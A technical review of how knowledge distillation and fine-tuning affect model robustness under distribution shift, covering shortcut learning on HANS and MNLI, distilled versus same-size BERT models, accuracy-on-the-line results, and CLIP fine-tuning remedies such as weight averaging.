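Kannangara and Dutta tested the coverage view more directly on language tasks by adding five paraphrases of each training example. In one experiment, a small student learned to find answers in Wikipedia passages and was then tested on real Google queries. With ordinary distillation, it scored 28 out of 100 on the queries, on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Adding the paraphrases raised that score to 52 but lowered the student's score on the original kind of question from 71 to 52. An operator whose customers mostly asked familiar questions would have done better with ordinary distillation.

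Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the original distribution. The benefit also depended on the task. Ordinary students had lost less accuracy under shift when classifying reviews as positive or negative, and on that task adding paraphrases alone lowered average accuracy on unfamiliar reviews in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 7 points.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) studied language and image models whose training data contained known shortcuts. Students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar data and often diverged from them where the shortcuts failed. This pattern reversed for the smallest students, and using a larger teacher did not reliably help.

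On average, ordinary distillation left the student 7.3 points behind its teacher on the shifted data. Cheng and colleagues then tried three ways to narrow this gap. Training on data with fewer shortcuts reduced it to 5.4 points, distilling through models of intermediate size to 5.9, and starting the student with some of the teacher's weights to 6.5. Better data helped most, as the coverage view predicts, but about three quarters of the gap remained.

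They also trained same-size controls without a teacher, which did somewhat worse than the distilled students on familiar data but almost exactly as well on shifted data. This counts against the view that imitation causes the loss of robustness. It fits better with the idea that small models are less robust however they learn, and that distillation improves their ordinary test scores without much effect on their robustness.

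### Learning more from the same inputs

A developer can also try to extract more information from the teacher for each input. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, start by defining what the student should inherit. Think of an e-mail as the product of several hidden variables, such as tone, product name and length. Hold the tone fixed and change everything else. If the model's output never changes, the model relies on tone alone. In their notation, a model f uses a set of variables I on an example when

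f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that has the same values as z on I

where z lists the hidden variables and g turns them into an input. A student is a good stand-in for its teacher if its outputs are invariant to the same changes. This is a stricter test than agreement on a fixed dataset, because it requires inputs in which someone has deliberately separated the variables.

Wu and colleagues joined each photo to a picture of clothing with a matching class number and added a box of random pixels whose position also correlated with the class. They varied which of these three cues appeared in the teacher's and the student's training data. When both were trained with the box, ordinary distillation produced a student that followed the box almost perfectly and made little use of the photo, though the teacher had the same bias.

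One alternative they tried, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty

‖J_s(x) − J_t(x)‖²

where J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each part of the input. The student then has to match how the teacher's answer would change if someone altered the input slightly, as well as the answer itself. In the toy example, this could reveal that the teacher is insensitive to the product name even when no e-mail in the transfer set contradicts it. On the images the effects were subtle. Students tended to match the teacher better and to learn less from cues that appeared only in their own transfer set, but agreement got worse when the two models' training data had little in common.

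Another alternative, contrastive distillation, trains the student's internal features to share as much information as possible with the teacher's features for the same input. It brought the student's outputs closest to the teacher's and strongly suppressed the box, but it also lowered accuracy by around 40% after a fixed amount of training. Wu and colleagues think longer training might recover the lost accuracy, but they did not test this.

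Their second experiment closely resembles the toy example. The input was a string of bits, and the teacher had learned a hard rule about whether certain bits added up to an odd number. In the transfer set, a simpler group of bits often gave the same answer. The student eventually learned the hard rule unless the simple cue was present in every transfer example. Learning took longer when the cue was more common, but Jacobian matching sped it up. A few examples without the cue can therefore be enough, as the coverage view requires, if the student has the capacity and is trained long enough. But these students were the same size as their teachers and the data were artificial, so the experiment does not show what a much smaller network would do.

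Matching internal features also helped with the wading birds. Chormai and colleagues used SubDistill, which finds the part of the teacher's internal activity most relevant to the five birds and trains the student to reproduce it. When every training photo contained a digit, SubDistill raised the students' scores from 46%, 32% and 24% to 86%, 67% and 58%. The students saw no new photos, so broader data is not the only possible fix. But Chormai and colleagues tuned every method on photos with random digits, which a developer unaware of the shortcut would not have. The method also needs access to the teacher's internal activity, which rules out most closed models.

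### What the two views predict

If the brittleness view is right, students should fall further behind their teachers on shifted data than one would predict from their scores on familiar data. The gap should be widest when a shortcut that worked in training leads to the wrong answer, and much of it should remain after the developer broadens the transfer set. Students should also stay confident as their accuracy falls, and ordinary held-out tests should not reveal the problem.

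The coverage view predicts that robustness depends more on the training data than on model size. A large model should lose robustness when a developer fine-tunes it on one narrow task, and a small student should keep much more of its teacher's robustness when the transfer set is broad. The kind of breadth should matter too. Training on e-mails in many styles should help a model handle a new style, but it won't weaken a shortcut that works in all of them. To weaken the shortcut, the developer needs examples in which it gives the wrong answer.

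A comparison with a same-size model trained without a teacher is still needed to tell whether imitation caused any of the loss. If broad data helps large students but not small ones trained for just as long, capacity is more likely to be the limit.

Even if the coverage view is right, an operator may have trouble using it. To add e-mails that contradict a shortcut, someone has to know about the shortcut or collect mail varied enough to include exceptions by chance. If the added e-mails cover only the shifts a developer thought of, the student could still fail on others.

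## Shortcuts in small language classifiers and their teachers

Much of the evidence on shortcuts in language models comes from one task, natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). MNLI, the usual training set, has about 393,000 such pairs. When a hypothesis in MNLI reuses only words from its premise, the premise usually implies it, so a model can often get the right answer by comparing words and ignoring grammar.

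### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS in which this shortcut fails half the time. One of its pairs is:

- Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor.
- Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor.

Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that compares vocabulary will answer "entailment", which is wrong.

HANS covers three versions of the shortcut. A model might predict entailment for any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise, as in this example. It might predict entailment for any unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "the actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced." Or it might predict entailment for any complete clause in the premise, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran." For each version, McCoy and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs from templates,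 and the shortcut gives the right answer on half of them.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model's "contradiction" and "neutral" predictions both count as non-entailment. Random guessing would score 50%, and so would a model that always took the shortcut, because it would get the entailment half entirely right and the non-entailment half entirely wrong.

The researchers trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a Google language model then among the best on the task. All four did well on ordinary MNLI. On HANS they were almost always right where the shortcut worked, and mostly scored below 10% where it didn't. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

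Few MNLI training pairs contradict the shared-words shortcut, so a model is under little pressure to learn anything better. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, with the latter making up less than 0.1% of the training set. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"). A model can handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it finds such a negation.

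BERT was probably capable of the necessary grammatical analysis, since other researchers had found that it could match verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame the training data more than the model's capacity. They also report that adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the problem.

### Models of the same size, with and without distillation

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT-base, the standard version of BERT, with smaller models on HANS. BERT-base scored 84.2% on ordinary MNLI and 59.8% on HANS. DistilBERT, a student with about 60% as many weights, scored 82.3% and 51.2%. The student was 1.9 points behind on the familiar MNLI data but 8.6 points behind on HANS.

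The teacher, BERT-base, was not very robust either. If both models were nearly always right on the HANS pairs where the shortcut works, BERT-base's score of 59.8% means that it got about 20% of the pairs where it fails right, and DistilBERT's score of 51.2% means that it got about 2.5% of them right. BERT-base already took the shortcut most of the time, so it had little robustness to pass on to DistilBERT.

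Du and colleagues summarise such comparisons with a measure called relative bias. For each model they compute

drop = (familiar accuracy − shifted accuracy) / familiar accuracy

and then

relative bias = drop of the small model / drop of BERT-base

A value above 1 means that the small model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT-base. On MNLI, the relative drop is (82.3 − 51.2)/82.3 = 0.378 for DistilBERT and 0.290 for BERT-base, which gives a ratio of about 1.30. The paper reports 1.289, but this small difference hardly affects the average over three tasks.

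The two other tasks were fact-checking and recognising duplicate questions, each with its own test of known shortcuts. As same-size controls, the study also included the first six layers of BERT-base and a six-layer model trained on general text without a teacher. The table's last column averages the relative bias over the three tasks.

| Model | Weights (millions) | MNLI | HANS | Average relative bias |
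|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 84.2 | 59.8 | 1 |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 82.3 | 51.2 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM (distilled) | 66 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 1.162 |
| First six layers of BERT-base | 66 | 80.8 | 51.6 | 1.155 |
| Six-layer model without a teacher | 66 | 81.6 | 52.2 | 1.130 |
| BERT-base with 40% of its weights pruned | 65 | 84.0 | 54.7 | 1.101 |

Du and colleagues conclude that compression itself plays a significant role, because the distilled models have a higher average bias than the controls. The figures support this only weakly. All four models with 66 million weights have an average bias well above 1, and the difference between the distilled and undistilled ones is much smaller than the difference between any of them and BERT-base.

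Relative bias also makes a distillation method look harmful if the method improves accuracy on familiar data but leaves accuracy on shifted data unchanged. On MNLI alone, MiniLM has a higher relative bias than DistilBERT, although it scores slightly better on both MNLI and HANS. Its lead is larger on MNLI than on HANS, so its drop between the two is also larger. The raw scores are more mixed. DistilBERT beat both controls on the two duplicate-question tests but lost to the six-layer model without a teacher on both fact-checking tests.

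HANS can't separate the small models very well. A model that always takes the shortcut scores 50%, and all four scored between 51.2% and 52.2%, so there was little room for one method to do worse than another. HANS scores can also vary by a point or more between random seeds.

DistilBERT and MiniLM had learned to imitate BERT-base on general text, and Du and colleagues then fine-tuned them on each task from the correct labels alone, so these models were not task-specific students in the sense used so far. Later in the paper, the researchers fine-tuned MiniLM with a teacher that had learned the task, which made it slightly more robust. Its HANS score rose from 51.4% to 53.7% and its average relative bias fell from 1.162 to 1.103, while its MNLI score stayed at 83.1%.

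### A new style compared with a broken shortcut

BERT looks much more robust when only the style of the text changes. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base on the part of MNLI that comes from telephone conversations. It scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. The same kind of model, trained on the same kind of data, failed badly on HANS, which is a correlation shift in the terms introduced earlier. The change in style is closer to a diversity shift.

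In the study's tests of thirteen models on seven datasets, pretrained transformers like BERT usually lost less accuracy under shift than older designs. When judging how similar two sentences are, one older network lost over 35% of its performance on unfamiliar text, while RoBERTa, a BERT variant trained on more data, improved slightly. The amount of pretraining data doesn't fully explain the advantage, because one of the older methods used word representations learned from 840 billion words or word fragments, compared with about 3 billion for BERT.

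Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that distillation can reduce robustness, based on DistilBERT's results on film reviews and reading comprehension. They warn that developers who test compressed models only on familiar data may miss such losses. But they did not compare DistilBERT with an undistilled model of the same size, so the loss could come from its small size rather than from distillation.

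They did find that the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar data was no smaller for larger versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT. This seems to conflict with the results of Du and colleagues, but the two studies covered different ranges of model size and mostly different kinds of shift. Extra capacity may help a model of 66 million weights more than one that already has over 100 million. It may also help more when the task contains a strong shortcut than when the writing style changes.

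### Teachers trained to resist shortcuts

BERT-base was a poor teacher of robustness because it relied on shortcuts itself. A developer could first train the teacher to resist shortcuts, so that the student might learn to resist them too. Cheng and colleagues tested eight methods for doing this, called debiasing methods, along with ordinary training.

Several of the methods use a second model that is deliberately biased. In one, the biased model reads only the hypothesis, not the premise, so it can only succeed by using a shortcut. During training, the developer multiplies the biased model's probabilities by the main model's and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the main model assigns 0.5 to each of two possible answers. If the biased model assigns 0.9 to the right answer, the combined probability is also 0.9, and the loss is about 0.1. If it assigns 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The main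 model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. The developer discards the biased model after training.

The study used five model sizes from each of four families, two for text and two for images. The smallest BERT had two layers and the largest had 24. For text, the out-of-distribution tests were HANS and a set of question pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Each control model was trained with the same debiasing method as the student, but without a teacher.

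On the text tasks, the teacher led the student by 0 to 5 points on shifted data, and the gap shrank as the two models became closer in size. But distilled and undistilled models of the same size scored within about one point of each other on shifted text, whatever the sizes of teacher and student. A developer who wants a small model to resist a shortcut would therefore do about as well by debiasing it directly as by distilling it.

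This is stronger evidence than the comparison by Du and colleagues because it covers many more combinations of sizes and methods. Debiasing should also raise at least some of the models' HANS scores well above the 50% floor, which leaves more room for a difference to appear. The result doesn't fully hold for images. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of photos, and with one size of teacher, the smallest distilled models scored 7.5 points below their controls on average.

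A larger teacher could even make the student worse. For the smallest student under ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one increased the spurious gap, the difference between accuracy on familiar and shifted data, from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a very small student lacks the capacity to follow a much larger teacher, and that imitation and debiasing may conflict during training. They add that the effect of distillation depends on the size of the training set, so it is risky to generalise from a single pair of models.

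Deliberate attacks produce similar results. *RoSearch* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used a program that replaces words in a film review until the model changes its answer. Under this attack, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 12.4%, and that of two students fell from around 90% to 7.1% and 6.2%. Extra training on attacked reviews raised BERT's accuracy under attack to 21.3%, but a student of this more robust teacher did little better than the earlier students, at 7.3%. An attack aimed at one particular model is much harsher than an ordinary change in data, and the study has no same-size control.

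### Trusting the teacher where its answers are stable

A developer who can't make the teacher robust might try to imitate only its more reliable answers. Kannangara and Dutta call their version of this idea invariance-weighted distillation. It has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites each training example, typically in five ways, changing features such as style and sentence structure while keeping the correct answer. The developer throws out any rewrite that changes it.
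2. The teacher answers the original and all the rewrites. The developer measures how much each pair of answers differs and takes the average, D.
3. Each example gets a weight of exp(−D/τ), where τ sets how severely the method punishes disagreement. The weights are then rescaled to average 1 in each training batch.
4. The student trains on every version. The weight applies only to the imitation part of the loss, so the correct label counts for relatively more where the teacher is unstable.

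If the teacher gives the same probabilities for all six versions of an example, D is 0 and the weight before rescaling is 1. If D is 0.5 and τ is 1, that weight is about 0.61.

Kannangara and Dutta support the weighting with a theorem. They split the teacher's probabilities for each version into an average over all versions and a deviation from that average. They treat the average as reflecting the meaning of the text and the deviation its surface. According to the theorem, the weighting reduces the influence of the deviations on the student's training, relative to that of the average. One of its assumptions is that the size of the deviations is unrelated to how much the student still has to learn about an example.

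The split can expose a shortcut as disagreement only if the rewrites change the feature it relies on. If every rewrite of an e-mail keeps the product name, a teacher that sorts by product name will give the same answer each time. Its reliance on the name then goes into the average, and the method treats the example as completely reliable.

The first experiments used ordinary distillation, and the students did much better on some shifts than others. The DeBERTa question-answering student from the last section fell from 70.64 to 28.23 on F1, a measure of word overlap, when tested on Google queries. A student that classified film reviews as positive or negative fell only 1.3 points, from 92.7% to 91.4%, when tested on Yelp reviews of businesses, though it fell 5.4 points on reviews of consumer products. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that question answering offers more shortcuts, such as where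 in a passage the answer usually appears.

That may be right, but the Google queries could also be harder for any model. The teacher's score would help settle this, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives it. The paper also has no undistilled control. It shows that students can lose a lot under shift, but not how much more they lose than their teachers or whether distillation is responsible. It is also unclear which models were used. The main text describes a DeBERTa student of about 71 million weights with a "base" teacher, while the appendix lists a student of 22 million and a "small" teacher of 44 million. The student figures may differ only because one includes the vocabulary table, but the teachers are different models.

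The rewrites produced about 95% of the improvement on HANS and almost all of it on the Google queries. On HANS, ordinary distillation scored 52.34%, adding the rewrites raised this to 60.95%, and adding the weights as well raised it to 61.45%. One likely reason the weights added so little is that they were quite uniform. In a sample of 5,000 MNLI examples, they averaged 0.87 before rescaling and never fell below 0.5, so the student treated most examples nearly alike. The weights mattered more for a student from the Qwen family, whose HANS score rose from 51.69% to 52.79% with the rewrites and to 54.95% with the weights as well.

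The developer also had to know what to change. For MNLI, the instructions to GPT-4.1-mini included raising and lowering the number of words that premise and hypothesis share, and breaking up misleading sentence structures. HANS tests these same shortcuts. The results show that examples aimed at a known shortcut can weaken it in a small student, but they are much weaker evidence about shortcuts that nobody has identified. On SNLI, where the shift is mainly in style, the same rewrites improved the DeBERTa student by only two points. The rewrites also lowered accuracy on familiar questions, and the weights did not recover that loss. The full method scored 51.40 on those questions.

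### Size, distillation and data

The study by Du and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of size from that of distillation. On HANS, BERT-base scored 59.8%, a six-layer model trained without a teacher 52.2%, and DistilBERT 51.2%. The model trained without a teacher therefore shows 7.6 of the 8.6 points that DistilBERT loses relative to BERT-base. This split is approximate, because both small models score close to 50% and the one-point difference between them could be due to chance. The larger comparison by Cheng and colleagues also suggests that distillation has little effect on robustness in either direction, at least on these tests.

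The number of weights alone probably doesn't explain the other 7.6 points. Du and colleagues pruned BERT-base, removing the weights that matter least, until it had 65 million, about as many as DistilBERT. This model scored 54.7% on HANS. A version with only 33 million weights scored 52.2%, the same as the six-layer model with 66 million. The pruned models kept all twelve layers of BERT-base and started from its weights, so depth or a better starting point may matter as much as the number of weights.

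Small models also recovered much of what they had lost when they were trained differently. Du and colleagues first pruned BERT-base to five degrees and measured how much its loss on each training example varied across the pruned versions. Examples with little variation tended to be easy ones a shortcut could solve. For these examples, they flattened the teacher's probabilities, which has the same effect as raising its temperature. At the strongest setting for MNLI, equivalent to a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. The student is therefore trained to be less confident on examples that a shortcut solves.

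MiniLM's HANS score rose to 57.8% with this method, compared with 51.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.7% after ordinary distillation on the task. This closed about three quarters of the gap to BERT-base without new training text. MiniLM's accuracy on ordinary MNLI also rose slightly, from 83.1% to 83.7%. A simpler method that only gives less weight to easy examples reached 55.6% on HANS. These results show that MiniLM had the capacity to rely on the shortcut much less than it did after ordinary training. They don't prove that small models can catch up, because BERT-base might also improve with the same treatment.

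More training data also helped. When Kannangara and Dutta increased the number of original training examples from 5,000 to 50,000, their DeBERTa student's score on HANS rose from 52.0% to 68.2%, while its score on ordinary MNLI rose only from 83.3% to 87.4%. This small student did considerably better on HANS than BERT-base did in the study by Du and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because DeBERTa is a newer design and the student was trained on rewrites aimed at the shortcut, but it shows that a small model with suitable data can beat an older, larger one without it.

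The data a small model sees before it learns the task also matters. *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019) compared small models that were first pretrained on general text with others that only imitated a teacher. On MNLI, with a transfer set of 1.3 million examples that differed slightly from the task data, the models with pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning did better at every size, by 12% on average. Combining pretraining with distillation did better still. These results are on in-distribution test data, so they don't directly measure robustness, but they show why a control needs the same pretraining as the student.

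These results fit the coverage view better than the brittleness view. Changing a small model's training data can shift its HANS score several times as much as adding a teacher does, so the developer of the e-mail sorter would probably gain more from adding training messages that contradict a known shortcut than from using a better teacher.

### Small specialists and general language models

An operator may be choosing between a small fine-tuned classifier and a general language model. The closest comparison in these studies is between Kannangara and Dutta's two students, each of which learned from a larger model in its own family. DeBERTa reads a whole text at once and suits classification. Qwen2.5-0.5B is a small general language model that produces text word by word and has about seven times as many weights. The table gives their scores after ordinary distillation, as F1 for questions and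 accuracy for the other tasks.

| Test | DeBERTa student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| HANS | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| SNLI, image captions | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Wikipedia questions (familiar) | 70.6 | 75.5 |
| Questions about news articles | 39.5 | 16.4 |
| Google queries | 28.2 | 40.9 |
| Film reviews (familiar) | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 91.4 | 84.7 |
| Consumer product reviews | 87.3 | 74.6 |

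The larger model is no more robust overall. It did better on familiar film reviews but clearly worse on both unfamiliar kinds of review, although its score on product reviews varied widely between runs. On questions, each student scored much higher than the other on one of the shifted tests. An operator could not have predicted these results from the scores on familiar data.

With the full method, DeBERTa's lead on HANS grew from 0.7 to 6.5 points. Kannangara and Dutta think this is because Qwen generates text, so harmless differences in wording make the teacher look unstable. That explanation seems doubtful, at least for HANS, because according to their appendix the Qwen models had a classification layer for this task, which outputs probabilities for the three labels as DeBERTa does.

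Both students had been fine-tuned on the task, so Qwen had as much opportunity as DeBERTa to learn the shortcuts in MNLI. A general model that follows a written instruction would not have been fine-tuned on those examples and might rely less on their particular shortcuts. None of these studies tests such a model on HANS alongside a small fine-tuned one, so their results don't show whether a general model with a good prompt would be the safer choice when the data change.

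## General vision models against models fine-tuned for one task

Vision researchers have made the comparison missing for HANS by testing a general image model on unfamiliar pictures before and after fine-tuning it for one task. The network stays the same size, so size can't explain a change in its robustness.

The familiar task is usually classifying images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the shifted data often come from five other collections. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected in nearly the same way as the original. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from random angles. ImageNet-A consists of photos that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified.

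### Accuracy beyond the line

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted sets too, so a high shifted score may only reflect general skill. To separate skill from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models. They fitted a line to the 78 that had ordinary training, with familiar accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

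effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(familiar accuracy)

where β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. The fit uses logit axes, where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to 67%, which allows for the difficulty of gaining another point near the top.

Suppose the line for some shifted test is

logit(shifted accuracy) = logit(familiar accuracy) − 0.57

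A standard model with 75% accuracy on familiar photos has a logit of 1.10. Subtracting 0.57 leaves 0.53, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 63% on shifted photos. If model A scores 75% on familiar photos and 69% on shifted ones, it exceeds that prediction by 6 points, which is its effective robustness. If model B scores 85% and 76%, its effective robustness is zero because the same calculation predicts 76%, even though it is more accurate than model A on both sets of photos.

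An operator choosing between A and B should still take B. Effective robustness is more useful for identifying which kinds of training help beyond raising ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy under distribution shift that a technique produces.

Most of the tested techniques for improving robustness did little on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2. Training on far more varied data sometimes helped, but it raised the most accurate models' ImageNetV2 accuracy only one or two percentage points above the level expected from their ImageNet accuracy.

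### Why the line exists

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar linear relationships between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data across more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. For 219 ImageNet models, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy on the transformed scale. On several datasets, changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it. On shifts like these, a smaller model should lose no more accuracy than its lower accuracy on familiar data predicts.

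Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple case. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. One class scatters around a point μ and the other around −μ, with a spread of σ in every direction. A linear classifier adds up the numbers with weights θ and answers according to the sign of the total. For the class around μ, the total has a mean of θ·μ and a standard deviation of σ‖θ‖, so

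familiar accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry the other class gives the same result. Now let the data shift. The centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction and β here is just a number, and the spread becomes γσ. Then

shifted accuracy = Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖))

When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so the term with Δ nearly vanishes. This leaves

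Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

which is a straight line on axes scaled by Φ⁻¹, a transformation much like the logit. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier that scores 90% on familiar data falls to about 82%, and one that scores 97.7% falls to about 92%. Classifiers differ in their weights, but the weights affect both scores through the same quantity, θ·μ/‖θ‖.

The derivation also suggests how a model could rise above the line. Its weights would have to favour the direction Δ, which is possible only if its training contained information about the shift. More data from the familiar source would not contain that information, but pretraining on other images might.

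Some shifts have no such line. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar images, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. An operator therefore can't rely on the line for a kind of shift that nobody has measured.

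### CLIP before and after training on ImageNet

The first models far above the ImageNet line were OpenAI's CLIP models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how an image network and a text network were trained together to match web pictures with their captions. To classify a photo, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the caption whose output best matches the photo's. This is called zero-shot use because the model has not been trained on the task's own examples.

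The best zero-shot CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. On seven shifted sets, the five above and two made from video frames, ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%. ImageNet-A probably exaggerates the contrast, because its creators chose photos that a network similar to ResNet-101 had misclassified.

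Part of CLIP's advantage came from its flexible labels. One of the video sets has a category for people, which ImageNet lacks, so researchers have to count an ImageNet model's predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver" as "person". With CLIP, they can use the label "person" directly. Using each test set's own category names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few sets.

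Radford and colleagues then fitted a new final layer to CLIP on ImageNet's training photos and left the other layers unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equate with about three years of progress in the field. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but it fell on the other four sets of still images, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Accuracy on the video sets hardly changed.

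These losses are small, yet nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, because the line predicts much higher scores on the shifted datasets at 85.4% ImageNet accuracy than at 76.2%, and the fitted model's scores had not risen to match. Even with 16 labelled photos per category, the fitted layer only equalled zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and was already less robust.

The results of a later study, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), are more favorable to fine-tuning. For every type of network examined, zero-shot CLIP became less robust after fine-tuning on ImageNet but kept a significant part of its robustness.

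### How fine-tuning distorts features

The layers of a pretrained network turn an input into features, and a final layer, the head, turns the features into an answer. To fine-tune the network, developers usually attach a new head with random weights and train everything at once. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) argues that this changes the features of the training inputs more than those of very different inputs. The head adapts to the changed features and is then less accurate on the very different inputs.

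In an invented example, a pretrained model measures the anger in an e-mail as a + b, where a counts angry phrases in formal language and b counts angry slang. The correct urgency score is 2(a + b). All the training e-mails are formal, so b is always zero during training. If the developer trains only the head, it learns to multiply the feature a + b by 2, so the model also scores angry slang correctly.

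Suppose the head starts at zero and the developer trains both layers in very small steps. The head's multiplier and the feature's weight on a rise together until their product is 2, with the weight at about 1.60 and the multiplier at about 1.25. The weight on b stays at 1 because no training e-mail contained slang. The model therefore computes 2a + 1.25b, which is right for every formal e-mail but underrates slang by more than a third.

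Kumar and colleagues prove that in simple linear networks with perfect pretrained features, training only the head gives no error on shifted data, while fine-tuning from a random head gives some error throughout training. Stopping fine-tuning early therefore doesn't eliminate this error.

They also tested real networks on six familiar datasets and ten shifted ones. One task was to recognise animals such as bears. The training photos showed black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted photos showed brown bears and polar bears. The table gives average accuracy for three ways of training the same pretrained networks.

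| Training | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network at once | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Final layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Final layer first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The last row shows the remedy, which is to train the head alone before training the whole network. The head is then already close to right when full training starts, so little change to the features is needed. On the animal photos, the features changed about 20 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. The extra step takes little computation because it trains only one layer.

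The results behind these averages vary a lot between datasets. Training only the final layer beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 18 points or more on three of the shifted sets, which account for most of the average difference. It did worse than fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which both closely resemble the familiar data. The direct evidence that fine-tuning distorts features is also modest. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar animal photos further than those of shifted ones, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%.

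### Averaging the weights

Feature distortion from a randomly initialized head can't fully explain why CLIP loses robustness when fine-tuned. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started from the head that CLIP builds out of captions, which already scores above 76% on ImageNet, and fine-tuning still reduced robustness. Fitting only the final layer, which can't alter the features, also slightly lowered average accuracy under distribution shift. In that case, the new head must have given more weight to features that work well on ImageNet but less well elsewhere, much like the shortcuts in MNLI.

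Their remedy is to average the network's weights before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ is the list of zero-shot weights and θ₁ the list of fine-tuned ones, the new model uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

with α between 0 and 1. The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run. The table compares versions of one CLIP model, with α = 0.5 for the last column.

| Test | Zero-shot | Final layer fitted | Whole model fine-tuned | Weights averaged |
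|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beats the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on every test. The fine-tuned weights started from the zero-shot ones, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between them. By contrast, averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points normally produces a network that does no better than guessing.

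The explanation is clearest when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The fine-tuned model tends to score its top answer above the others by a wider margin than the zero-shot model does on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model tends to have the wider margin on most of the shifted sets. When their top answers differ, the average therefore tends to follow the model better suited to the data.

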